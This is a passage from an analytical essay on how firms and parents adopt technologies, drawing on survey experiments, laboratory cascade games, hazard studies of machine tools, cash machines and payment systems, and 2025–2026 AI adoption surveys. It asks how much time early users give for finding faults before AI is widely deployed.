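The parents had a reason to answer honestly. One in every hundred would receive either the subscription or a cash bonus of random size. She would get the subscription if the price she had named was higher than the bonus, and the cash otherwise. A parent who named a price above or below what the subscription was worth to her therefore risked getting the option she wanted less.

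Each parent named the price they would pay for the software if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in the state used AI. The average price rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points, from about $17 at 20% to about $28 at 80%. The software was the same in every case, so parents would pay more only because more teenagers used AI.

All the parents read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they are using it. A random half also read about a field experiment in which high-school students who had used AI without restrictions did nearly 20% worse in quantitative reasoning once they had to work without it. On average, parents who read about the experiment came to believe that AI damages students' skills, while the other parents still thought it improves them. But the price they would pay fell by only 36 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

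The warning did make parents more likely to want AI banned for all students. Bursztyn and colleagues found that 57% of parents given the warning would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of parents not given it.

A parent can favour a ban on AI and still let her child use it without contradicting herself. Her child would fall behind in class by giving up AI alone, but if all the children gave it up, hers would keep the skills without losing ground to the others. About a fifth of the parents who held both positions gave a reason like this in their own words, more than gave any other reason. One wrote, "I don't want them to fall behind their peers."

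Two smaller experiments suggest that parents didn't take other families' choices as a sign that the product was good. In one, 674 parents learned that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The higher number didn't significantly improve their opinion of the product, and it didn't make them less willing to ban AI. A hypothetical version with 200 parents gave the same result. The evidence therefore favours fear of falling behind over learning from others much more clearly among parents than among firms.

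### When a warning does reduce demand

The warning left demand unchanged in the first experiment but reduced it in a second, which Bursztyn and colleagues ran with 999 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada. The second experiment was almost identical, except that nobody read the message about AI's benefits. The same warning cut the average price from $22.49 to about $18.27, or by nearly a fifth.

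The warning also weakened the influence of other families. Parents offered $2.09 more for every ten-point rise in other teenagers' use without the warning, and $1.41 more with it. As a result, the warning lowered their offers by about $2 when 20% of other teenagers used AI and by about $6 when 80% did. If social pressure made parents disregard bad news, we would expect the warning to have a smaller effect when more teenagers used AI.

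The researchers describe the effect as fairly muted and suggest that parents worry less about falling behind when nobody has just reminded them of the benefits. ECONtribute, a German research cluster that took part in the study, announced the *PNAS* publication in *AI for homework* (2026). The announcement gives only the main result, that information about risks had virtually no effect on what parents would pay, so anyone who relies on it would underestimate what a warning can do.

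An incident report about an AI system resembles the second experiment if it reaches a company on its own, and the first if it arrives in the same week as a vendor's sales presentation. Vendors will make sure that the two often arrive together. Even a warning that works can lose its effect as adoption grows. For the warned parents, a rise of about 30 points in other teenagers' use would have cancelled out the average reduction of $4.22.

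The safety case for gradual deployment depends on people acting when they hear of a fault. If firms behave like the parents in the main experiment, they will believe the warning, buy the system anyway and support a rule that stops everyone from using it. Finding a fault early then helps only if an authority can impose that rule before most firms have adopted the system. A school can do this for its own pupils within a week. Few industries have anyone who could act so quickly, and an agreement among rivals to hold back would be hard to enforce. The warning did make a rule easier to pass, however, a benefit that adoption figures would not show.

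Firms may respond differently from parents. A company can be sued, and it may have lawyers and insurers who react strongly to a report of harm, which could make it more responsive. But a parent bears much of the harm to her own child, while a company may pass the harm on to strangers, which would make it less responsive. There are also reasons for caution about the findings on parents. About half of the people asked to name a price failed a test of whether they understood the payment method, and the researchers excluded them. The rest named all four prices together, which may have encouraged them to make each one higher than the last. Nearly 95% of the teenagers in the main experiment already used some AI tool, so the parents were mostly deciding whether to pay for a better one.

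### Guessing games in the laboratory

People readily copy one another when nothing is at stake. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 1969 experiment in which Milgram, Bickman and Berkowitz had assistants stare up at nothing in particular, and crowds gathered to stare with them. In laboratory experiments on information cascades, participants have money at stake. They usually take turns guessing a hidden fact. Each has a private clue and can see the earlier guesses but not the clues behind them.

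Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, credit Anderson and Holt (1997) with the first laboratory evidence of cascades. Real people sometimes set aside their own clue and joined the herd, as the perfectly rational firms in the models do. Hung and Plott (2001) found that people still did this under different reward rules.

But Weizsäcker (2010) combined the data from many such experiments and found that participants copied others too rarely, following their own clue more often than was good for their earnings. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2013) added more data, changed the method and found a weaker bias. De Filippis and colleagues (2022) found the bias only when a person's clue conflicted with what others had done.

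That conflict is the case that matters for a cascade. On this evidence, a firm whose own trial went badly while its rivals were all buying would trust its trial more than the theory predicts. Like the overconfident manager in the cascade models, it would make the cascade more likely to break.

Copying does more damage when people decide in groups. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) compared the usual one-at-a-time game with one in which four people chose at once, after seeing earlier groups' choices. Suppose three of the first four people choose red, and the next four see this and all choose red. The third group sees seven reds out of eight and may take them for seven separate pieces of evidence, even though the second group mostly copied the first. A careful reasoner would discount the repetition and might sometimes go against the latest group. Participants rarely did so, and on average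 they would have earned more by relying only on their own clues. If firms make the same mistake, a technology that spreads in waves will look better tested than it is.

Agranov and colleagues found that imitation can also help. Their 606 participants had to work out whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls, in a ratio of six to four. In each of a game's 20 rounds, each person guessed the colour and then saw one ball drawn from the urn. In the main version, they played in groups of eight. Some groups saw every ball that any member drew, and others also saw every member's past guesses.

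People who could see others' guesses about the urn were right more often than people who could not. The guesses contained no new information, since everyone could already see the balls they were based on. A perfect reasoner would have done equally well without them, and seeing them risked starting a herd. People relied on the guesses mainly when the numbers of red and green balls were so close that it was hard to tell which was larger, in effect letting others do the counting for them.

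This is a reason to watch competitors. A hospital with plenty of public data about an AI system may still learn from what other hospitals concluded from the same data, particularly if the data are confusing.

Agranov and her colleagues also tested the more common situation, in which people see what others do but not why. Participants who saw the others' guesses as well as their own balls did better than those who saw only their own balls. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four unless the balls were also public. By the last round, a person who relied on the 19 balls she had drawn herself could expect to be right about 81% of the time, while a person who correctly counted all 152 balls drawn by a group of eight would be right more than 99% of the time.

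For AI systems, this suggests that the next firm may learn little more from a hundred visible adopters than from ten, unless those adopters also publish what happened when they used the system. It also gives developers a reason to release the results of early trials and not just a list of customers.

These experiments show clearly how people handle evidence because the researchers know the right answer and control what each participant sees. The same controlled setup leaves out most of what makes competitors behave as they do. Participants earned $20 for a correct guess and $5 for a wrong one, whatever the rest of the group did, and they lost no customers by guessing late. A wrong guess about an urn also harmed no one else, and the participant could change it in the next round.

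### Choosing when to move

Most of the laboratory games fix the order or the rounds in which people act, so they can't show whether anyone would rather wait. Çelen and Hyndman (2012), in *An experiment of social learning with endogenous timing*, studied the case in which people also choose when to act. Such experiments are the natural way to test Chamley and Gale's prediction that firms delay investing to see how many others invest. To test preemption, an experiment must also reward people for moving before a rival.

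The game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, which Hendricks used to question how hard firms race, comes closer to that. Its players waited longer than the preemption models predict, which is mildly encouraging. But they knew exactly what each move would pay, so they could not learn anything about a hidden fault by waiting.

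## Statistical studies of past technologies

Economists study adoption outside the laboratory using records of when each firm in an industry first bought a machine or joined a system. These are real decisions, but firms were not randomly assigned to see their rivals adopt. The records therefore show how fast technologies spread much more clearly than why.

### Slow national curves, faster local ones

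The best-known finding is that technologies usually take years to spread. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied American farmers' switch to higher-yielding hybrid seed. He fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the data for each state and for smaller districts, which summarized each area's history in three numbers: when farmers started switching, how fast they switched, and what share of their corn land they eventually planted with hybrids. Differences in how profitable the switch was explained much of the variation between areas.

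Hybrid corn seed first went on sale in 1925. *Adoption Curves and Social Interactions* (Brock and Durlauf, 2009) reports that it covered 0.1% of US corn land in 1933 and 96.3% in 1960. Iowa's farmers began well before Alabama's, and some regions switched much faster than others. The national curve combines these regions, so it rises more gradually than many of the regional curves. Although farmers in late-adopting states could learn from years of experience elsewhere, farmers in regions that switched quickly had less warning than the national figures suggest.

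*Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) examined twelve important innovations in four industries. On average, it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to start using an innovation, though the times varied widely.

A logistic curve shows what those speeds mean for a hidden fault. If p is the share of firms that have adopted, the curve follows

dp/dt = θp(1 − p),

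so adoption is fastest when half the firms have adopted. Suppose 1% of firms have the technology at the start and half have it ten years later. A fault that takes two years to show will appear when 2.5% of firms have adopted, and a fault that takes five years will appear when 9% have. If half the firms have the technology after only five years, the figures are 6% and 50%. At the speeds Mansfield found, early users would therefore expose most two-year faults in good time, which supports gradual deployment. Five-year faults are a much closer call.

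Economists can't tell from the shape of the adoption curve whether firms influenced one another. Brock and Durlauf show that firms that ignore each other can produce the same logistic curve if their gains from the technology differ in the right way. To look for influence, economists need adoption dates for individual firms.

### How a hazard study works

In *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects*, Karshenas and Stoneman used data on when British engineering plants adopted computer-controlled machine tools. The data came from a 1981 survey of 1,056 plants, of which 267 had adopted the tools by the end of 1980. The paper first circulated in 1990 and appeared in a journal in 1993.

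| Years | Plants without the tools at the start | Plants that adopted | Share that adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–70 | 1,056 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 1971–72 | 1,050 | 11 | 1.0% |
| 1973–74 | 1,039 | 16 | 1.5% |
| 1975–76 | 1,023 | 55 | 5.4% |
| 1977–78 | 968 | 72 | 7.4% |
| 1979–80 | 896 | 107 | 11.9% |

The last column is a rough adoption hazard. It is somewhat too low for the early years because some of the plants opened after 1968.

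A hazard study asks what raises or lowers this chance. The usual model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

The baseline h₀(t) depends only on time, and each x is a circumstance, such as the plant's size or the number of plants in its industry that already have the tools. If the coefficient on that number is 0.05, each additional adopter is associated with a hazard about 5% higher. Plants that never adopted also contribute to the estimate, because each year without adoption is evidence about the hazard.

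The estimated effect of rivals' adoption depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The number of adopters grows over time, but so do other things that make a technology attractive, such as the supply of trained staff. A model with a constant baseline will tend to attribute the effects of all of them to rivals. Karshenas and Stoneman estimated that, with a constant baseline, one more adopter in a plant's own branch of engineering was associated with a hazard about 11% higher, at average values of the other variables. When they let the baseline rise with time, this fell to about 6%.

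### Machine tools and cash machines

Karshenas and Stoneman tested two predictions of the timing games. The first is that each adoption makes the technology less profitable for everyone else and so lowers the hazard of adoption, but their estimates had the opposite sign. The second is that firms will hurry to adopt when many rivals are about to. They found weak signs of this when they treated engineering as a single industry. But when they counted only adopters in a plant's own branch, which should contain its actual competitors, the effect had the wrong sign for 70% of plants. They concluded that there was little evidence for either prediction.

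The effects of differences between plants were clearer. A plant with 100 more employees had a hazard of adoption about 6% higher. Plants adopted sooner when demand for the industry's products was growing, and later when the price of the tools was about to fall.

Other things being equal, a plant's baseline hazard was about 17 times as high in year 12 as in year 6. Karshenas and Stoneman took this as strong evidence that knowledge of the tools spread from users to non-users. That is plausible, but better software or more trained machinists would have produced the same rise.

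The survey also missed plants that had closed before 1981. Among those it covered, 19% of the adopters and 29% of the non-adopters closed over the next few years. Plant managers may have been right to fear falling behind, or large plants may have been more likely both to adopt and to survive.

Studies of American banks give more support to the idea that rivals matter. Hannan and McDowell (1987) found that a bank became more likely to adopt cash machines when its rivals did. They assumed a constant baseline, which may have exaggerated the effect. But Sharma's *Behind the Diffusion Curve* criticised restrictive assumptions about the baseline in earlier work and still found that a bank was more likely to adopt when a larger share of its market already had the machines. A badly chosen baseline therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

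Adoption in the same industry also depended heavily on the individual firm. Larger banks adopted sooner, and so did banks in markets that a few firms dominated, as *The Determinants of Technology Adoption* (Hannan and McDowell, 1984) had already found. *Adoption of Technologies With Network Effects* (Saloner and Shepard, 1995) found that banks with more branches and more deposits adopted earlier, and that branches mattered more than deposits. A cash card is worth more to a customer if it works in fifty places than in two, so a bank with many branches has a reason to adopt early whatever its rivals do.

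Gourlay and Pentecost (2000), in *The Determinants of Technology Diffusion*, followed 98 British banks and building societies from 1972 to 1997. The number that already had cash machines did not significantly affect adoption by the rest. Size, profitability, growth and experience with an earlier kind of cash dispenser did affect it.

Gourlay and Pentecost found a significant link between adoption and the number of firms about to adopt, which fits the idea of a race. But they measured firms' expectations by what rivals actually did the following year. A price cut or a fashion that lasted two years would produce the same link without any racing. They also state that a positive coefficient means later adoption, but then interpret positive coefficients as earlier adoption.

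A finding of no effect is ambiguous, because a rival's adoption can make a technology look both more trustworthy and less profitable, and the two effects may cancel out. The balance can also shift as a technology spreads. *A Dynamic Analysis of the Adoption of a New Technology* (Levin, Levin and Meisel, 1987) used two hazard models to examine how the influence of market structure changed as optical scanners spread through American food stores. Sharma found such changes for cash machines. A single average for the whole period can therefore hide a strong influence in the early years, when a warning would be most useful.

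### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

The clearest sign of preemption comes from newspapers. Hoppe describes a study by Genesove of American dailies that could switch to offset printing presses between 1964 and 1967. Where one of a town's two papers had closed, the remaining paper was less likely to adopt the new press. We would expect this if papers had been adopting to stay ahead of each other, but a town that has just lost a newspaper may also be a poor place to invest.

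Hoppe's survey also reports Weiss's finding that makers of printed circuit boards were less inclined to adopt a new assembly method when they were unsure how much the technology would improve. A firm that expects a better version soon has a reason to wait for it instead of adopting the current one.

Studies disagree about whether moving early is an advantage. Tellis and Golder, also in Hoppe's survey, found that almost half of the pioneers in 50 markets for new products failed and that later entrants did better on average. *The Returns to Early Adoption of Information Technologies*, a study of cash machines in Spanish savings banks, found that early adopters' advantages could last even after the other banks had caught up. Both findings may be right, because launching a new product is riskier than installing a machine that other firms have already tested. The Spanish result is more relevant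 to a bank deciding whether to install a proven system, and it gives the bank a reason to adopt quickly.

### Eleven thousand banks and their neighbours

The most careful attempt to isolate the influence of other adopters is *Network Externalities and Technology Adoption* (Gowrisankaran and Stavins, 2002), which examines the automated clearinghouse, an American electronic system for payments such as wages and mortgage instalments. A payment goes through only if both banks use the system, so each bank that joins makes it more useful to the others. The study followed about 11,000 banks over eleven quarters from 1995 to 1997 and measured this influence in three ways.

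They first compared each bank with itself over time, after removing the national trend. When the share of other banks within 30 kilometres that used the system rose by ten percentage points, a bank with an even chance of using it became up to 4.7 points more likely to do so. This method rules out explanations based on permanent differences, such as a town with unusually keen customers, but not a local advertising campaign that persuades several banks in the same quarter.

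Gowrisankaran and Stavins then used the size of neighbouring banks to estimate how much banks influence each other's adoption. Large banks join more readily because they can spread the fixed cost over more customers, but a neighbour's size gives a bank no direct reason to join. So if banks with larger neighbours join more often, their neighbours' adoption should be the reason. By this estimate, a 10-point rise in adoption nearby raised a bank's own chance of adopting by about 9 points. The estimate would be too high if large banks tended to be in places where demand for electronic payments was strong anyway.

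The third method uses places where one local bank's only neighbours were small branches of big banks. A big bank joined the system for all its branches or for none, and it wouldn't change that policy because of one small rival in one town, so its decision was nearly independent of the local bank. In these places, a ten-point rise raised the local bank's chance of joining by 4.4 points, with a 95% range of about 1.7 to 7.1. The estimate rests on only 237 observations, mostly from isolated rural areas, but it is the hardest of the three to explain away.

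The data also suggest local waves of adoption. In areas where few banks used the system at first and more joined later, the share of deposits held by banks using it usually rose to between 80% and 100%. Because the figures are weighted by deposits, one large bank's adoption could account for much of such a rise.

Adoption was still slow nationally. After more than a decade, about a third of the banks still didn't use the system in a typical quarter. A later study of the same system, *Quantifying Equilibrium Network Externalities in the ACH Banking Industry* (Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran), found that the main obstacle was the fixed cost to customers of starting to use it. Neighbours can therefore have a clear effect on when a firm adopts and still matter less than the ordinary cost of switching.

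Gowrisankaran and Stavins attribute all of the neighbours' influence to network effects, a term they extend to banks learning procedures from one another. They found that a bank responded to how many neighbours had joined but barely to how many payments those neighbours made. They infer that banks wanted more partners to exchange payments with, but the result is also consistent with banks copying a decision they could see.

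### Why adopting together doesn't prove herding

Suppose nine of a region's ten hospitals buy the same AI system for reading scans in one spring. Several things could explain this. The supplier may have cut its price. The hospitals may be of similar size, and the system may have become profitable for them at about the same time. They may want to exchange results in a shared format. Each may fear losing patients to the others, or may have taken its neighbours' purchases as proof that the system works. Preemption can also cause adoptions to cluster, as in the timing games.

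The econometrician Charles Manski named part of this difficulty the reflection problem. A hospital's choice tends to match its group's average whether the group influences the hospital, the hospital influences the group, or something else influences them all. More data of the same kind don't help researchers tell these explanations apart. They need something that directly affects some firms but not others, like the distant head offices in the payments study or the random announcements in the survey experiments.

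As with the cafés, the cause doesn't affect the warning time, so a safety team needs only the adoption dates to work out how long it has to find a fault.

The team needs to know what caused the rush in order to lengthen that time. If it was a discount, the supplier can offer it to a few hospitals at a time. If the hospitals were copying one another, published trial results would give them better evidence than each other's choices. Hospitals that need a shared format could start with a small group that exchanges results only among its members. If hospitals are afraid of losing patients, these measures may not be enough, and they may need a rule that binds them all.

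### Jumps in the curve

Brock and Durlauf propose using the adoption curve to detect whether firms influence each other. In their model, each firm adopts once its yearly gain from the technology covers the interest on the cost. The gain grows as the technology improves and may also grow as more firms adopt.

For example, suppose that each of ten firms adopts a technology once it would earn the firm 100 a year. In year 0 it would earn 90 for the first firm, 88 for the second and so on down to 72 for the tenth, and each amount rises by 2 a year. If firms don't affect one another, one adopts each year from year 5 to year 14. If each adoption adds 1 to the amount for every other firm, they adopt six months apart and finish halfway through year 9. If each adoption adds 3, the first firm's adoption in year 5 raises the second firm's amount to 101, so the second adopts too. This leads the third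 to adopt, and so on, so all ten adopt at once.

A sudden jump in adoption is evidence that firms influence one another, provided nothing else at the time explains it. A smooth curve doesn't rule out influence, because weak influence speeds up adoption without causing a jump. Weak influence can still greatly shorten the warning time. If the technology has a fault that takes three years to show, four of the ten firms will have adopted it by then with no influence, seven with weak influence and all ten with strong influence.

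Hybrid corn shows how the effect of an outside event can look like herding. In the drought of 1936, hybrids did much better than ordinary corn, and demand for the seed rose sharply as the news spread. Adoption would have jumped even if no farmer cared what the neighbours planted. Sutch's *The 1936 Corn Belt Drought and Adoption of Hybrid Corn* uses the fact that the drought hit western Iowa and eastern Nebraska hard but largely spared Ohio and Indiana. Comparing the two areas can help separate the effect of the weather from that of the neighbours.

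Brock and Durlauf's other test is to look for groups that adopt a technology sooner than others even though they stand to gain less from it. If educated farmers would gain more from a new seed but less educated farmers adopt it first, influence within the groups is a likely reason. The test assumes that the less educated farmers aren't more skilled in ways researchers can't observe.

Neither test can isolate competitive herding. Brock and Durlauf's test detects any benefit that one adopter brings to others, including ordinary network effects. They also assume that each adopter is small enough to ignore its own effect on the others, so their model leaves out preemption. With yearly data, a ten-month wave of adoption looks the same as a jump.

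### First use and depth of use

Like the timing models, nearly all these studies look only at a firm's first use of a technology. Battisti and Stoneman (2003), quoted in the Spanish study, found that a technology's spread within firms tends to lag behind its spread between firms throughout the process. A curve of first adoptions can therefore greatly overstate how much work depends on the technology.

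The study of Spanish savings banks begins in 1988, when every bank in it already had at least one cash machine, so a curve of first adoptions would have stayed at 100% from then on. Yet the banks went on adding machines over the next 16 years. The study lists email, flexible production systems and smart meters among other technologies that spread gradually inside organisations, and cites a 1992 paper by Levin, Levin and Meisel on scanners in grocery stores.

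This can keep exposure low even after a wave of first adoptions. If 90% of firms adopt in the same month but each uses the technology for only 5% of its work, a fault can affect 4.5% of the industry's work. If only 20% of firms have adopted but each uses it for 80% of its work, a fault can affect 16%. Wide but shallow use may also be a good way to find faults, because many different firms are trying the technology and none depends on it yet.

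How long the shallow phase lasts depends on the technology. A bank has to buy and install cash machines one at a time, but the American banks that joined the electronic payments system did so for all their branches at once. Software that runs on a supplier's servers is more like the payments system, since a firm can extend it to every office without installing anything. The delay comes from retraining staff and changing procedures. Battisti and Stoneman doubted that learning alone could explain why a technology so often takes decades to spread within a firm.

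### Have adoption lags shortened?

The studies so far mostly cover the middle and later twentieth century, and technologies may spread faster now. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but this varied widely between countries and technologies. Newer technologies were adopted sooner after their invention than older ones.

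This kind of lag measures only the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, so a shorter lag doesn't by itself mean a shorter warning time. A technology could arrive within five years and then take thirty more to spread among the country's firms. But when lags shrink, countries that used to adopt late have fewer years of other countries' experience to learn from.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that poor countries' adoption lags have moved closer to those of rich countries over the past two centuries, but the gap in how intensively they use a technology once it has arrived has widened. Even when countries adopt a technology at similar times, then, a fault that depends on heavy use would tend to show up first in the rich countries, and the others might have time to respond.

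## How AI has spread among organisations since 2022

American firms are taking up AI at about the speed of the innovations Mansfield studied, which took five to ten years on average to reach half the firms in an industry. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the second half of October 2026, 25.0% said they had, according to the results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If use keeps growing at the past year's pace, half of American firms will be using AI in early 2029, a little over six years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

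By this measure, adoption has been gradual. If a fault took a year or two to appear, most firms would not yet have adopted AI when it did. But the Census figure includes firms whose staff opened a chatbot only once that fortnight as well as firms whose staff rely on AI all day. It also doesn't show which company's model a firm uses, and firms that adopted years apart may now depend on the same one.

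### Why estimates range from 18% to nearly 90%

Published AI adoption rates vary so widely that a writer could find one to support almost any view. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from the end of 2025, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) discusses two other widely quoted figures.

| Source and date | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
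| Census Bureau, December 2025 | US firms that use AI | 18% |
| Survey of individuals, November 2025 | US workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of executives, November 2025 | US workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Survey of executives, November 2025 | US workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US customers of Ramp, a spending platform, that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
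| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Respondents in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI | Nearly 90% |

Part of the gap comes from firm size. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, and in the Census figure each counts as much as a bank with 50,000. Large firms use AI more, so the rate rises when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Allen thinks differences in whom the surveys sample and count probably explain most of the variation. But Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the Census data by employment and got 32%, far below the executives' 78%. Much of the gap must therefore come from the questions or the people answering them. Executives may know more about their firm's AI than whoever fills in the Census form, or they may feel pressure to report using it. About one in ten Census respondents answer that they don't know.

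Measured adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", which leaves out uses such as advertising. When it began asking about any business function, the reported rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Among EU firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales.

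In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again to comply with an executive order. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Bureau now asks firms about their use of "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. The national rate hardly moved. It was 24.6% before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% after it.

Ramp's figure comes from actual payments, so it doesn't depend on survey wording or respondents' memory. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents it as the share of "all businesses", but it covers only Ramp's customers, who may be keener on new software than most businesses. The figure also misses free tools and AI features inside other products.

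The worker figures better indicate how many people a fault could reach, while the firm figures better indicate how many separate organisations could notice and report it.

### From one firm in ten to nine in ten

A survey with too narrow a question can still measure how fast adoption spreads, if the question stays the same. On the logistic curve used for Mansfield's innovations, ln(p/(1 − p)) rises by θ each year, so going from 10% to 90% adoption takes 4.4/θ years.

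Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) gives the early Census figures, and Willison has averaged the later ones by firm size. Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) includes Eurostat's figures for Europe. The most recent national figure comes from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The last column applies the formula to each pair of figures.

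| Firms | Start | End | 10% to 90% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, AI in producing goods or services | 3.7%, September 2023 | About 10%, late 2025 | 9 years |
| US, AI in any business function | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, October 2026 | 9 years |
| US, at least 250 employees | About 30%, early 2026 | 40.7%, October 2026 | 6 to 7 years |
| EU, at least 10 employees | 8.1%, 2023 | 20.0%, 2025 | 8 years |
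| Finland | 38%, 2025 | 55%, 2026 | 6 years |

The two American questions give very different levels of adoption but the same speed. Fitting the curve to all 24 surveys between November 2025 and October 2026, instead of just the first and last, also gives about nine years, from September 2024 to mid-2033. But adoption seems to be speeding up, since the surveys up to April 2026 imply about eleven years and those since May imply about seven.

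If 10% of firms already use a technology and adoption continues at the nine-year pace, a fault that takes two years to show will appear when 23% of firms use it. A fault that takes five years will appear when 58% do. For two-year faults, this supports the case for gradual deployment.

The forecasts are less reliable than the measurements. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to only 8.1% in 2023. A logistic curve fitted to those two figures would have implied that going from 10% to 90% would take well over a century, but the share more than doubled in the next two years. American adoption is still in the first part of its curve, where a better product or a frightening accident could easily change the slope.

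Firms' plans may give some notice of a change in AI adoption. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper described by TechInformed, compares what firms expected with what happened six months later. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025, their expectations were much more accurate. Over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. A regulator could watch for a jump in these plans, but firms that rush to adopt because a rival has just done so won't have planned it six months ahead.

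### Large firms and banks move sooner

National averages don't show the groups in which rivals are most likely to adopt AI together. In spring 2026, AI was used by 39.7% of American firms in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and only about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). At the national pace of adoption, retail is nearly three years behind the information sector. Bonney and her colleagues found that between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used AI.

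Europe has similar gaps. In Ireland, 57.7% of large enterprises used AI in 2025, but only 17.2% of small ones did, according to the Central Statistics Office. Finland's 2026 survey found that 96% of enterprises in publishing, content production and ICT services used AI. National rates in 2025 ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* in The Brussels Times. At the EU's recent pace, Romania would take about five years to reach Denmark's 2025 rate.

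A shop in Bucharest therefore has years to learn from other people's mistakes, while a large American bank has less time. Allen reports that the share of American financial firms using AI to produce goods or services rose by 127%, or 9.3 percentage points, in the year to September 2025. At that speed, finance would go from 10% to 90% in under five years. Using the broader question, the Census Bureau found no significant change in finance between December 2025 and May 2026. Adoption seems to have risen quickly and then paused, though the change of question between the two periods makes it hard to be sure.

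A burst of adoption can also happen without rivalry. ChatGPT became available to every firm at once in late 2022, and the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI jumped in the following months.

### Many users, little reliance

Most organisations that use AI don't yet depend on it. In Allen's figures for November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work and 35% had used it in the past week, but only 12% used it every day, up from about 9% a year earlier. At that rate, daily use would take about 14 years to spread from 10% to 90% of workers, compared with about 10 years for any use.

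*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over three years.

Use is also narrow. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American firms using AI had introduced it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. In 66% of the firms that used it, AI helped people with their tasks without taking any over. Job advertisements suggest that heavy investment is even more concentrated. Indeed Hiring Lab found that almost 90% of advertisements mentioning AI came from 1% of companies, though the largest employers post far more advertisements of every kind.

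Few firms let AI make decisions on its own. In a Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized EU companies, 42% used AI or other software to help manage their work and staff (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026). Most described their use as limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions.

Organisations use AI widely but shallowly, which suits gradual deployment. An obvious fault does little damage because a person usually checks the result, and it is easy to go back to working without AI. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed how many people they employed. Most firms therefore still have staff who could do the work without it.

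Some firms have gone further and found it more expensive to reverse course. Klarna, a payments company, replaced 700 customer service positions with AI assistants, but the assistants gave customers worse answers and the company had to rehire people. Customers could see the fault, and Klarna could find new staff. A firm might find it harder to recover if its AI had been making unnoticed errors in its accounts for two years.

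But years of light use reveal little about faults that appear only when an AI system works unsupervised for hours, or when employees have stopped checking it. Software developers have probably moved furthest beyond light use, because their tools already write code and run commands. Michaela Greiler, a software engineering researcher quoted in LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026), warns of "code review surrender", in which engineers approve AI-written changes after a glance. If that spreads, organisations will become less able to notice faults just as those faults begin to matter more.

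The move from light to deep use could also be much more sudden than first adoption was. A firm that already pays for an AI service can give it more authority by changing a setting. If rivals do this within the same few months, the adoption rate won't change. In the euro-area experiment, news about competitors raised planned spending on AI, which suggests that rivalry can push firms to deepen their use.

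### Colleagues who try the same tool

Outside the experiments, the most detailed evidence on following comes from one company. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of software engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026, all of whom could use Copilot CLI, an AI agent that writes code and runs commands on their computers. The study used a weekly hazard analysis to test whether engineers were more likely to start using the tool if their colleagues had used it in the past fortnight, allowing for differences between weeks and between divisions of the company.

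Whether an engineer tried the tool was most strongly linked to its use among the people who shared her manager's manager. If more than a quarter of that group used the tool, her odds of trying it were 216% higher than if none did. For example, if 5% of engineers in groups with no users tried the tool in a given week, about 14% of those in groups with more than a quarter using it would. An engineer's odds were 82% higher if her own manager used the tool, and 54% higher if at least a quarter of the people who exchanged code reviews with her did.

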